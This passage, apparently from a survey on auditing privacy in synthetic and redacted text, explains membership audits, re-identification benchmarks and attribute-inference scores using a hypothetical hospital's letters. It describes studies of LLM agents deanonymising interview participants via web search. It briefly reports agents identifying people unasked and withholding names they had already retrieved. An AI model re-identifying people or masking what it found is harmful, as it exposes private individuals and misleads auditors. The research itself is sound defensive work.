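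where the sum runs over all records, used or held out, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, here 5%. If T exceeds its expected value by at least t, the auditor concludes that the release depends on the records. Subtracting the margin also gives a 95% lower bound on the used share of the matches:

A = (T − t) / total matches.

This share leads to a bound on epsilon. Under differential privacy with parameter ε, seeing the release can multiply the odds that a record was used by at most e^ε. If half the records were used, the odds start at one to one, so the expected used share of the matches can be no more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε). A larger share requires a larger epsilon. For any p, the bound is

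ε ≥ ln(A / (1 − A)) + ln((1 − p) / p),

and the last term is zero for an even split.

Amin and colleagues tried this on Finance, a public collection of 55,940 fictitious financial documents. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a random half of the documents and sampled 100,000 synthetic documents from it. Of the identifiers that occurred in only one original document, 763 appeared in the synthetic text. Of these, 492 came from documents used for fine-tuning and 271 from held-out documents.

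Without any learning, about 381.5 of the 763 matches should be with used records. If every match belonged to a different record, the sum of dᵢ² would be 763 and the margin would be √(½ × 763 × 3.00), or about 33.8. The observed count of 492 is far above the threshold of 381.5 + 33.8 = 415.3. The lower bound on the used share is (492 − 33.8)/763, or about 0.60, so epsilon is at least ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

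The published lower bound on the share is 0.590, which gives an epsilon of at least 0.36. The bound is slightly lower than it would be if every match came from a different document. If three identifiers from one document all match, a single coin toss put all three in the same half, so they provide less evidence than matches from three documents. The formula accounts for this by squaring dᵢ, so that the document adds nine to the sum instead of three.

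With copied text, this correction can change the conclusion. A copied passage of 50 words contains 355 different sequences of 11 to 20 words, and they all depend on the same coin toss. When Amin and colleagues audited rewritten New York Times comments, 1,358 matched sequences came from used comments and ten from held-out ones. But the lower bound on the used share was only 0.308, below the 0.5 needed to show leakage. A bound that low means the matches were so concentrated that they provided about as much evidence as three independent ones.

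The 0.36 for Finance is a lower bound on the generator's epsilon, meaning only that a smaller epsilon is hard to reconcile with these matches. The model had no differential privacy, so its true epsilon could be far higher or infinite.

The raw count is also misleading in the Finance result. Amin and colleagues describe the 271 held-out matches, about 36% of the total, as phantoms. But chance matches were just as likely in the half used for training, so about 271 of its 492 matches would probably have occurred anyway. That leaves roughly 221 matches, or 29% of the total, attributable to training. The audit cannot identify which matches these are, so the hospital could not tell a particular patient whether the model had leaked their number or produced it by chance.

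### The same documents with private training

Amin and colleagues repeated the experiment with differentially private training at an epsilon of 10. Only 26 identifiers matched, 15 from used records and 11 from held-out ones. The lower bound on the share from used records was 0.302, so the test found no evidence of leakage.

The fall from 763 matches to 26 overstates how much private training protected the used records. Matches with held-out records also fell, from 271 to 11, although neither model had trained on those records. Perhaps the privately trained model wrote fewer realistic identifiers. It is fairer to compare the excesses, which were about 221 without private training and 4 with it.

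The second result is also much less certain. With 26 matches, each from a different record, the test reports leakage only if at least 20 come from used records. If the used share had been about 64%, as it was without private training, the expected number would have been only 17, and the test would usually have missed the leak. The experiment is consistent with private training having worked, but it could not reliably have detected a moderate leak.

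### What rewriting leaves behind

An audit based on the released text is particularly useful when a hospital rewrites text through a commercial service, because the hospital has no model to attack. Amin and colleagues ran their audit on all six datasets in the Gemini rewriting experiment described earlier.

The model did not always follow the instruction to leave out personal identifiers. In rewrites of LinkedIn job postings, 116 identifiers from the used postings remained, compared with 5 matches from held-out ones. The lower bound on the share of matches that came from used postings was 0.836, which implies an epsilon of at least 1.6. The 116 were less than 1% of the identifiers in the used half, but chance cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

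The table gives the identifier matches for all six datasets. The next column shows how well similarity in meaning separates the most unusual used records from the most unusual held-out ones. The last column has the results of a canary audit on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Identifier matches (used / held-out) | AUC from similar meaning | AUC from canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times comments | none reported | 0.93 | 0.51 |
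| Tweets | none reported | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Job postings | 116 / 5 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Panorama+ (fictitious personal profiles) | 1 / 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 17 / 14 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Panorama (fictitious online posts) | 37 / 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Searching for identifiers would have made the newspaper comments look safe, because the detection tool found only 35 rare identifiers to match in 100,000 comments. But a person's opinions can be distinctive even if they don't name that person. One reader complained that football's governing body never punished three Colombian clubs with links to drug traffickers. The closest rewrite makes the same complaint in different words and names the same clubs and trafficker. Someone who had heard the reader argue about this would probably recognise the complaint.

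Panorama showed the reverse. Identifiers leaked, but similarity in meaning was almost useless for telling members from held-out records (AUC 0.52). Amin and colleagues illustrate the leakage with a biography of a childcare worker called Richard Hunt, whose closest rewrite has the same name and occupation but a different birth date and different parents. Held-out records had matches almost as close, so even a striking pair proves little without the control group.

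Similarity in meaning worked best on rewrites because each record used had a counterpart in the release. A model fine-tuned on the records blends many of them. On the three datasets that Amin and colleagues tested this way, the same score had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.53.

A better prompt might reduce the leakage from rewriting. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on 5,000 fictitious patient records, plus 100 canaries that each listed a drug with an invented name, such as "Mabsartinib". The first prompt asked a model to paraphrase each record and preserve every medical fact. The second asked it to replace any detail distinctive enough to identify the patient with a plausible fictional one. In the paper's example, the paraphrase kept the patient's name, address and invented drug. The second prompt led the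 model to make up a new name and address and replace the invented drug with a real one.

The team then fine-tuned models on the rewritten records and measured the probability those models assigned to the invented drug names. The prompt about distinctive details gave better privacy with every rewriting model tested, and more capable rewriters generally did better. Software that removed only standard identifiers gave little protection, because it left the drug names in place.

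An invented drug name makes a good canary because a model is unlikely to produce it by chance. Some invented names are easier to guess than others, so Zhao and colleagues used a model without fine-tuning as a baseline. Their experiment measures what a model trained on the rewrites retains, not what a person could learn by reading them. A rewrite that changed the drug but kept the rest of an unusual medical history could score well and still be recognisable. Running the coin-toss audit on rewrites made with the stricter prompt would test for this, but neither team ran it.

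### Comparison with canaries

The canary audit in the table, the word-pair attack of Meeus and colleagues, barely exceeded chance on any of the rewritten datasets, partly because a good paraphrase changes most of the word pairs. But the two audits also scored different records. The similarity test used the most isolated 5% of real records, while each canary had a real opening and a machine-written ending. Meeus and colleagues had inserted canaries up to 16 times, and Amin and colleagues do not mention repeating theirs. The similarity test detected more on these datasets, but the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from the method.

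The results were closer for text from fine-tuned models without differential privacy. On Finance, a score based on copied word sequences had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.48 for canaries. On Panorama+, the canaries did better, with 0.56 against 0.48. An attack that used the model's probabilities reached 0.62 on Panorama, where the best score from the text was 0.53. This gap is expected, since the attacker has access to the model as well as its output.

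A clearer advantage of the coin-toss audit is that it uses only the release and the records, whereas the canary audit needs four extra reference models and a synthetic corpus from each. The coin-toss audit also produces examples from real records, which a hospital manager may find easier to assess than an AUC for fictitious patients.

### When finding nothing means little

The coin-toss audit covers only the details someone chose to look for. If the hospital searches for phone numbers and copied phrases, it will miss a synthetic letter about "nearly a dozen hand-reared wading birds". The newspaper comments showed that this choice matters in practice. Testing for every kind of detail helps, but three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore use a stricter threshold for each test.

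The count also combines everyone's matches, so it would hardly change if one patient's phone number leaked in every release and all the other matches were coincidences. The attack by Yao and colleagues could find such a person because it compared many datasets generated with and without the same record, but it required training 1,000 models for each person tested.

Amin and colleagues found no matching identifiers or word sequences in text from a privately trained Panorama+ model, so their matching tests had nothing to count. The canary audit had a statistically significant AUC of 0.56 on the same kind of release. This was one positive result among many tests and may be a false alarm, but the lack of matches does not rule out a real leak.

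The held-out group also has to be large enough. Holding out half the letters leaves the generator with less to learn from, so the hospital might prefer to hold out only a tenth. Nine-tenths of the matches would then be with used letters even if nothing leaked. With the margin above, the audit would need at least 150 matches from different letters to detect anything, even if every one of them was with a used letter. With an even split, six would be enough. (An exact binomial calculation lowers these numbers to 29 and five.)

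The hospital also has to split the letters before it generates anything. If it has already used all 10,000, it has no control group, and letters from the following year would be a poor substitute because they would mention new staff and new drugs. A good result for a corpus made from half the letters doesn't necessarily apply to a later one made from all of them, since the later corpus could leak details from the letters held out of the first.

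## Testing sanitised documents by re-identification

If the hospital redacts and publishes all 10,000 of its letters, nobody needs a membership inference attack to find out whose letters it used, because it used everyone's. Many patients will have told friends about their appointments anyway. The harm comes when somebody works out which letter is about a particular patient and reads the rest of it. This is re-identification, which means using outside knowledge to link a released document to a person.

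A membership test also can't show how well a letter was redacted, because the correct answer is "yes" whether the redaction removed only a surname or everything except "Dear colleague".

A document that hides who it is about can still be traced to its original. Lison and Anderson (2025) call this linkage risk in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*. The simplest attack searches the original collection for phrases from the edited document. If a court judgment is online in full, searching for one unusual phrase can reveal what was redacted. Lison and Anderson's defence finds word sequences that, alone or in combination, occur in fewer than a chosen number of documents, and has a language model reword them until the search fails.

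Outsiders cannot search the hospital's original letters, so they have to start from what they know about the patient.

### From three known facts to a whole letter

Xin and colleagues designed their test of sanitised text around this kind of outsider. For the heron keeper's letter, it would go like this:

1. A language model splits the original letter into claims that each state a single fact.
2. The attacker gets three of these claims in different words. A neighbour might know that the patient looks after wading birds, used to work on the canal and has had a cough since the spring.
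3. The attacker searches the release for the document that best matches the three claims.
4. A language model judges how far that document supports the claims in the original letter. The result is a semantic distance, which is 0 if the document supports everything and 1 if it supports nothing.

Suppose the search finds the right letter, and the judge gives each claim a distance of 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Claim in the original letter | In the redacted letter | Distance |
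|---|---|---|
| Her name is Ada Finch | Blanked | 1 |
| She was born on 4 May 1961 | "In her sixties" | 0.5 |
| She worked as a lock-keeper | Unchanged | 0 |
| She keeps eleven tame herons | Unchanged | 0 |
| She has had a cough since March | "For some time" | 0.5 |
| She drinks half a bottle of whisky a day | Unchanged | 0 |
| She once took an overdose | Unchanged | 0 |
| Her HIV test was positive | Unchanged | 0 |

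The average is 0.25. The neighbour started out knowing about the birds, the canal and the cough, and now also knows about the whisky, the overdose and the HIV test. If the search had returned the organ tuner's letter instead, most of the distances would have been 1. The score depends both on whether the attacker finds the right letter and on what information is left in it.

A score based on shared words would often give a different result. If a rewrite replaced the whisky claim with "consumes spirits daily, far above recommended limits", almost no words would match, but the neighbour would learn much the same thing. Word overlap can also be high when the meaning has changed. "She has a history of seizures" contains five of the six words in "She has no history of seizures".

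Xin and colleagues ran their test on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that describe patients, and on WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They compared tools that remove identifiers with synthetic text from GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on the private records with and without differential privacy. They concluded that current methods often give a false sense of privacy. These were some of the distances for MedQA:

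| Released text | Semantic distance |
|---|---|
| Original, unsanitised | 0.15 |
| Identifiers removed with Microsoft's Azure tool | 0.26 |
| Ordinary synthetic text | 0.52 |
| Synthetic text with differential privacy, epsilon 1,024 | 0.90 |

They read Azure's 0.26 as meaning that 74% of the information remained. This is unsurprising, because the tool looks for names, dates and numbers, while most of what a medical record reveals is in ordinary prose. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gives examples of details that can leave sensitive facts recoverable after explicit identifiers are removed, including occupation, geography, family relationships and medical history over time.

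Private synthesis had by far the best privacy score, even though an epsilon of 1,024 makes the formal guarantee meaningless. But the text no longer helped with the exam questions. Accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.42, below the 0.44 that Xin and colleagues obtained with no patient text.

This may be too harsh a test of synthetic text, because an exam question concerns one patient and a privately generated record is not supposed to describe any real patient closely. The hospital's researchers want to know which treatments work across thousands of people, and a corpus could help them even if it were useless for diagnosing the heron keeper. GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019, and a stronger generator might have preserved more.

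### What the 74% measures

The 74% comes from subtracting 0.26 from 1. Unsanitised text scored 0.15, so the same calculation gives 85% for text that had lost no information. Presumably the attacker sometimes linked the claims to the wrong record, or the judge missed support that was there. Dividing 0.74 by 0.85 suggests that Azure's tool left about 87% of what this test could detect, rather than 74%.

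The top of the scale is also uncertain, because a letter about one patient with pneumonia will support several claims about another patient with pneumonia. Xin and colleagues had no control group of held-out records such as the coin-toss audit used, so their results do not show how much support comes from similarities between patients.

A control group would probably make little difference for redacted letters, because a correct link leads to the patient's own letter. It matters more for synthetic letters. Ordinary synthesis scored 0.52, but some of the remaining 48% could be details that any plausible medical record would contain.

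Xin and colleagues added to this problem by giving the generator each original record's question and answer when they produced the MedQA text. If the question asks for the best long-term treatment and the answer is a gout drug, even a model that never trained on the record will probably write about somebody with gout. Some of the apparent leakage may therefore have come from the prompt. The 0.90 for private synthesis suggests that the prompts alone revealed little, although a model trained with a lot of noise may also follow its prompt less closely. Repeating the test with a generator trained on everything except the target record would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training on the record.

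None of this shows that identifier removal is adequate, but it does make 0.52 a poor estimate of how much a synthetic corpus would reveal if the hospital sampled it using general prompts.

### Counting the people who fit

Semantic distance measures how much of a letter's content remains after sanitisation, but a letter can keep most of its content and still describe thousands of people. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how easily an attacker could pick the right person out of the US population.

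They took 100 profiles from census microdata and had GPT-4.1 write a text about each one, in the form of a medical appointment, a meeting or a conversation with a chatbot. Every text conveys five indirect identifiers, which are facts that many people share, such as state of residence, date of birth or occupation. Most also contain an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. After an anonymisation tool has edited the text, GPT-4.1 tries to infer the identifiers from what is left.

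If the attacker recovers a direct identifier, the risk is 1. Otherwise, it is the estimated probability of picking the right person from everyone in the country who fits the recovered facts. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if the risk is above 0.2, which corresponds to fewer than five people fitting those facts.

Some facts matter much more than others, as a rough calculation shows. Rhode Island has about 1.1 million residents. If half are women and their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, about 19 women share any given date. If one in ten is divorced, about two are left, so the risk of re-identification is around one half. In California, with 39 million people, the same facts would fit about 67 women, for a risk of 1.5%. The share of identifiers that a tool removed would be the same in both cases, despite the difference in risk.

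The table gives the share of people re-identified when the text stated the identifiers in standard form, stated them in an unusual form such as slang or odd formatting, or only implied them:

| Anonymisation | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's open-source tool) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
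| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure did best on stated identifiers, partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text, while GPT-4.1 removed less of the surrounding text. When identifiers were in standard form, the tools usually caught names and phone numbers, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations of indirect identifiers. When the formatting was unusual, the tools missed many direct identifiers, especially the tools that recognise names and fixed patterns.

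Re-identification rates can also depend on the language of the text. In a smaller comparison, the rate after anonymisation with Presidio was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish, while the rate after GPT-4.1 hardly differed. *Do Text Anonymizers Generalize Across Contexts?*, which extends the benchmark to Malaysia, reports rates of 23% to 29% for stated identifiers after anonymisation by language models.

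The figures for implied facts are weaker evidence about the tools, because the attacker succeeded only 32% of the time on the original texts, which left little risk to remove. With 100 texts, a rate near 30% also has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

These rates don't apply to an average patient, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people whose five facts made them nearly unique, to stress-test the tools. They also assumed that the attacker can find out who fits the recovered facts, which might require a register of everybody's birth dates.

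Their most useful result for a hospital comes from testing Staab and colleagues' iterative anonymiser. In this method, one model predicts personal attributes from the text and another rewrites the text until the predictions fail. When they gave the anonymiser the full list of attributes in the benchmark, the re-identification rate for standard-form identifiers fell to 2%. The rate was 44% with five of these attributes chosen at random, and 56% with Presidio's general list. A tool can therefore do extremely well on a test when it is given the list of attributes in advance, and still do poorly on the next set of documents.

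The benchmark's own list is also short. It has nine indirect identifiers, and keeping herons isn't one of them.

### Attackers that search the web

Someone trying to identify the heron keeper would probably start by searching for the herons. In 2026, several teams gave this work to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and decide what to do next based on the results.

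An agent can re-identify people without searching the web if the attacker already has a list of candidates. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave agents 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings from one of them, with their dates shifted by up to three weeks and about half of the ratings changed by a star. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the specialised algorithm from the original attack (60.2% with a looser date tolerance). Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the algorithm, at 53.3%. Both agents needed only a general description of the task, whereas the algorithm had to be designed by experts.

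Agents may also identify people without being asked. In a benchmark by Ko and colleagues that presented the task as ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A researcher who asked an agent to combine the hospital's letters with a named dataset could learn a patient's identity by accident.

The first web-search tests used a real release, the 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work that Anthropic published in December 2025. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work and had an agent look for the publications. The agent found them for six. Some were theses, which identify the speaker because they have a single author, while others only narrowed the search to a list of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and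 cost less than 50 cents.

Li reported the results to Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection and made two more identifications that they judged to be wrong. They also attacked the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. Their agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between one and four dollars to attack.

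Both rates are easy to misread. Six of 24 is 25%, but six is only 4.8% of all the scientists interviewed. The forum users had all publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they had made little effort to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. They expect the share of wrong accusations to apply to other people more reliably than the share of successful ones.

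With real interviews, nobody can be sure which identifications are correct unless the participants confirm them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoid this problem by generating 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose identities they know. They chose people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about their work. A model then wrote interviews that hint at facts from those pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell a sample of these interviews from real ones.

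Wen and Li tested 15 model configurations, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without any search, using only what they had learned in training. Removing information about a document's subject from the web would not stop an attacker with one of these models.

The agents' main difficulty was finding the right page. The search results contained the person's name for at most 53% of the interviews, but when the name appeared, the agents gave the right answer 91% of the time. For six configurations, only 18% to 45% of all the names the agents suggested were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those they marked as high confidence. Someone who ran such an agent on all 10,000 hospital letters could therefore keep only the high-confidence matches and have a much shorter, mostly accurate list.

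### Sanitising against an agent

Removing names does little to stop these attackers. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group, sanitised them in several ways, and attacked the results with three agents. They measured how useful the sanitised text remained by checking whether a reader could still connect a fact about the speaker's background with something the speaker had said about AI. The original interviews contained 4,758 such connections.

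| Method | Interviews re-identified, by attacker (of 53) | Connections preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal prompt | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Iterative anonymiser | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, choosing attributes for each interview | 2 to 7 | 76.1% |
| Word-by-word private rewriting, epsilon 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
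| Word-by-word private rewriting, epsilon 140 | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

The detailed prompt protected people less than the minimal one, perhaps because it also listed what the model should preserve. Private rewriting at an epsilon of 10 stopped every attack by destroying the text. (That epsilon applies to each token, so the guarantee for a whole interview is far weaker than the number suggests.)

Li and colleagues' system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to look for details that could identify the speaker. It then masks the risky passages, writes several sets of replacements and chooses among them by checking what an attacker could infer and how much useful content remains. Attackers identified 3 to 14 interviews when AURA looked only for eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, and 0 to 7 when it could add attributes for each interview. This fits the result for the iterative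 anonymiser in RAT-Bench, where the list of attributes mattered more than the rewriting method.

If an attacker identifies none of 53 interviews, the true re-identification rate for similar interviews could still be as high as about 5.5%, at 95% confidence. Results also depend on the attacker. For one AURA variant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made no re-identifications and GPT-5.4-mini made seven.

Wen and Li's tests on the synthetic interviews were less encouraging. They used 143 interviews that at least one agent had identified before any further editing. After Presidio masked names and other entities, at least one agent still identified 85.3% of them. Averaged over 12 configurations, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered average accuracy to 45.9%. They then trained a small model on what the agents had searched for, so that it could find risky passages. Deleting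 those passages, which made up 2.6% of the text, lowered accuracy to 35.1%.

An auditor can easily mistake an agent's refusal for successful anonymisation. When Wen and Li instructed the agents not to identify anyone, average accuracy dropped to 21.6%, the lowest figure in their comparison. But the agents had already retrieved the name in 37% of the cases where they withheld it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, although the right name had appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes, so they used the older GPT-4.1 instead. The hospital should count refusals separately and include a model that attempts the task, since a real attacker would choose one.

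### People who leave no trace online

Scientists with publications, forum users with LinkedIn pages and people who introduce themselves on Reddit are unusually easy to find. Most patients have less about them online, and their medical histories are rarely public, so an agent would probably identify a smaller share of them. Even if web searches rarely succeeded, the heron keeper's neighbour could still recognise her from things that no search engine has indexed.

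Human readers can roughly judge this risk. *Anonpsy* (2026), which presents a graph-based method for rewriting psychiatric case histories, had raters judge whether a knowledgeable insider could plausibly connect a rewritten history with a particular person. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means at risk, ordinary rewrites by a language model averaged 2.8 and the new method's averaged 1.5. These scores are opinions from 50 paired ratings, and nobody tried to identify a patient. But the raters could consider each history as a whole, which a fixed list of attributes does not capture.

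The hospital could also test its letters against a closed list of its own patients. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) starts with a database of candidate profiles containing information an attacker might have, and reports how many candidates remain plausible for each released document. In the standard form of the conformal method, the hospital would first run its attack on, say, 99 letters whose patients it knows, and use the 90th highest of the true patients' scores as a cutoff. For a new letter, it would keep every candidate who scores at or above the cutoff. If the new letter is like the others, this set contains the right patient at least 90% of the time.

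A set with one person in it is a clear warning, but a set of 400 is harder to interpret because the letter may be vague or the attack may be poor. The attack can also use only the details in the profiles. If they contain only age, sex and postcode, the heron keeper may appear to be one of 400 patients, even though anyone who knows about the herons could pick out her letter at once.

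## How inference scores can mistake misdirection for privacy

An attacker who cannot link a redacted letter to a patient may still work out the patient's sex, age or occupation from it. Testers measure this risk by giving the released text to a language model and asking it to guess. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer such facts from ordinary online posts, even after anonymisation. *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) uses a version of that paper's prompt, which tells the model it is an expert investigator in a guessing game and asks for its reasoning and three best guesses.

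The simplest score is the share of guesses that are right, and a release looks more private as that share falls. But someone could guess right without using anything from the patient's letter, and the information may still be in the release even when they guess wrong.

### Where a correct guess comes from

Suppose the hospital publishes synthetic letters, and the heron keeper's neighbour wants to know whether her cough is bird fancier's lung, a disease that people get from breathing in dust from feathers and droppings. The neighbour's estimate depends on what the hospital has published:

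| What the neighbour can read | Estimated probability of the disease |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Synthetic letters generated without her letter | 30% |
| Synthetic letters generated with her letter | 90% |

The neighbour's prior of 5% comes from general knowledge. The rise to 30% comes from a pattern in the population, because the synthetic letters show that many bird keepers with a long cough have the disease. The neighbour would have learned this even if the heron keeper had never been a patient. Only the rise from 30% to 90% depends on her letter, perhaps because one of the synthetic letters describes a woman with tame herons and gives the diagnosis.

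A no-text baseline removes the prior but counts the remaining 85 percentage points as leakage. Comparison with a release made without her letter leaves only the 60 points that depend on it. (The hospital would have to average over several corpora, since chance affects what each one contains.)

Generating new corpora for every patient takes a lot of computation. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, use a less demanding control for tables of personal data. They run the same attack on people whose records the generator never used, and treat its success rate on them as the part of the attack's success that comes from general patterns. They also compare the attack with random guessing to check that it works at all.

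Researchers disagree about whether the middle step counts as a privacy violation. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that it does not. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can infer that his risk is higher, even if the studies were done before he was born. They write that calling this a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

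Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, agree that many attacks only exploit such patterns, but still see a risk. In one experiment on hospital records, their attacker picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker with 5,000 similar records was correct for 62% of them without the hospital's model and 64% with full access to it. For an attacker with only 50 records, access to the model raised the figure from 24% to 50%. That attacker had learned about the population from the model, which can expose people whether or not their own records were in the training data. Withholding a letter would not protect a patient from this, and the hospital could prevent it only by removing patterns that its researchers want.

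Redacted letters are simpler, since each one exists only because of the patient's own record. A no-text baseline is therefore a reasonable control for a single edited document.

### An editor that reverses the clues

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, use this baseline in a score for edited documents. Let p be the probability that the attacker model gives to the true answer after reading the text, and let π be the probability it gives without the text. The score is

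(p − π) / (1 − π), limited to the range 0 to 1.

If the attacker initially gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and the text raises it to 0.8, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The text has moved the attacker 60% of the way from the baseline to certainty. If the probability instead falls to 0.1, the formula gives −0.8, which the limit raises to 0, the same score as for a text that leaves the probability at 0.5.

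To show what this limit hides, the team built an editor that hospitals should not use. It takes text in which another editor has blanked the words that reveal a person's sex, and fills the blanks with the opposite forms. For example, "She has osteoporosis and lives with her husband" becomes "He has osteoporosis and lives with his wife". The attacker might still guess from the osteoporosis that the patient is a woman if the words are only blanked, but if they are reversed, it will probably give the wrong answer, "male", with confidence.

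On the MedQA patient descriptions, with GPT-4o-mini as the attacker, the reversed text had the best privacy score of the eight versions compared. It averaged 0.536, while the blanked text averaged 0.659 and the text before either edit averaged 0.842. These averages also cover occupation. For sex alone, the reversed text pushed the attacker clearly below its baseline in 74% of cases, and the blanked text did so in 26%.

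Duong and colleagues then told the same attacker that the editor had reversed the words. The attacker's average probability for the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769, although the released text was unchanged. A general benefit from knowing the editing rules cannot explain the rise, because the attacker gave the true sex less probability than before when the team described the rules of four ordinary editors to it.

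The clipped score did not always favour the reversing editor. On a collection of European court judgments, it showed no clear difference between reversed and blanked text, contrary to the team's prediction. Several better-known scores ranked the reversed text as the most private on both collections.

### Why accuracy and log loss have the same fault

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the attacker gives to the true answer. It is a good measure of prediction, and a higher loss means a worse prediction. The trouble starts when a tester treats bad prediction as good privacy. For a patient whose sex the attacker would guess at 50% without the text, the scores are:

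| Probability of the true sex | Clipped score | Top guess | Log loss | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Right | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0 | Undecided | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | Wrong | 3.00 | 0.45 |

The middle row shows an attacker who has learned nothing. Accuracy and log loss make the bottom row look more private than the middle row, while the clipped score makes them look equally private. But when there are only two possible answers, an attacker who is reliably wrong can get the right answers by reversing each guess.

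On MedQA, the attacker named the right sex for 25.8% of people in the reversed text, with an average log loss of 14.51, and for 67.6% in the blanked text, with an average log loss of 1.33. Once the attacker knew the rule, its accuracy on the reversed text rose to about 80% and its log loss fell to 0.58.

The last column of the table shows how often Duong and colleagues found that the text moved the attacker's probability by more than 0.05 in either direction. The reversed text did so in 98.0% of cases and the blanked text in 89.7%, so the reversing editor now looked worse.

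A reversal can also show up in the AUC, which here is the probability that the attacker rates a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman. The reversed text had an AUC of 0.18, so reversing every guess would give 0.82. The blanked text had an AUC of 0.74. Ranking the editors by distance from 0.5 moved the reversing editor from first place to sixth of eight.

A two-sided measure can show that the text changed the attacker's beliefs, but not that the attacker could recover the truth. An editor that chose "he" or "she" by coin toss would also mislead people, but no rule could recover the original pronoun. To test recovery, the hospital has to tell the attacker how the editor works. It is sensible to assume the attacker knows this if the method is public.

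The reversing editor is artificial, but misleading the attacker is a published approach to anonymisation. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a text to suggest a chosen wrong value, such as a low income for someone with a middle income. Its best version reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, averaged over eight attributes. This may protect people if the false value is chosen at random from many possibilities, but if there are only two values and the suggested one is always wrong, an attacker who knows this can infer the true one, as with the reversing editor. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. In both, the release contains false statements about patients, which could mislead the hospital's researchers as well as attackers.

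Ordinary editing can produce a milder version of the problem. One of the team's own editors, which mostly replaces words such as "he" with "they", lowered the share of MedQA cases that leaked the person's sex by 27 percentage points. About a third of that drop came from cases where the attacker's prediction moved towards the wrong sex instead of back to its baseline.

### How much depends on the attacker

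Duong and colleagues also repeated their comparisons with two other attackers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B. For each pair of releases, they recorded whether one was clearly more private than the other. Changing the attacker changed 124 of 504 verdicts. In only five of these did the release that had looked more private now look less private. In the other 119, a clear difference became unclear or an unclear one became clear.

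In court judgments, replacing revealing words with neutral ones was more private than blanking them against GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, but the order reversed against Llama. All three differences were statistically clear, though none was larger than 0.042 on the scale from 0 to 1. When two editors score this closely, testing against a single attacker is not enough for a hospital to choose between them.

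An attacker can also answer about the wrong person. For the first person named in each judgment, GPT-4o-mini's guesses about sex had an AUC of 0.98 before the extra editing. For everyone else the AUC was 0.32, because the model tended to give the first person's sex. Pooling the two groups gave an AUC of 0.53, which is close to chance and would have hidden the almost perfect guesses about the people named first.

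### Everyone else in the letter

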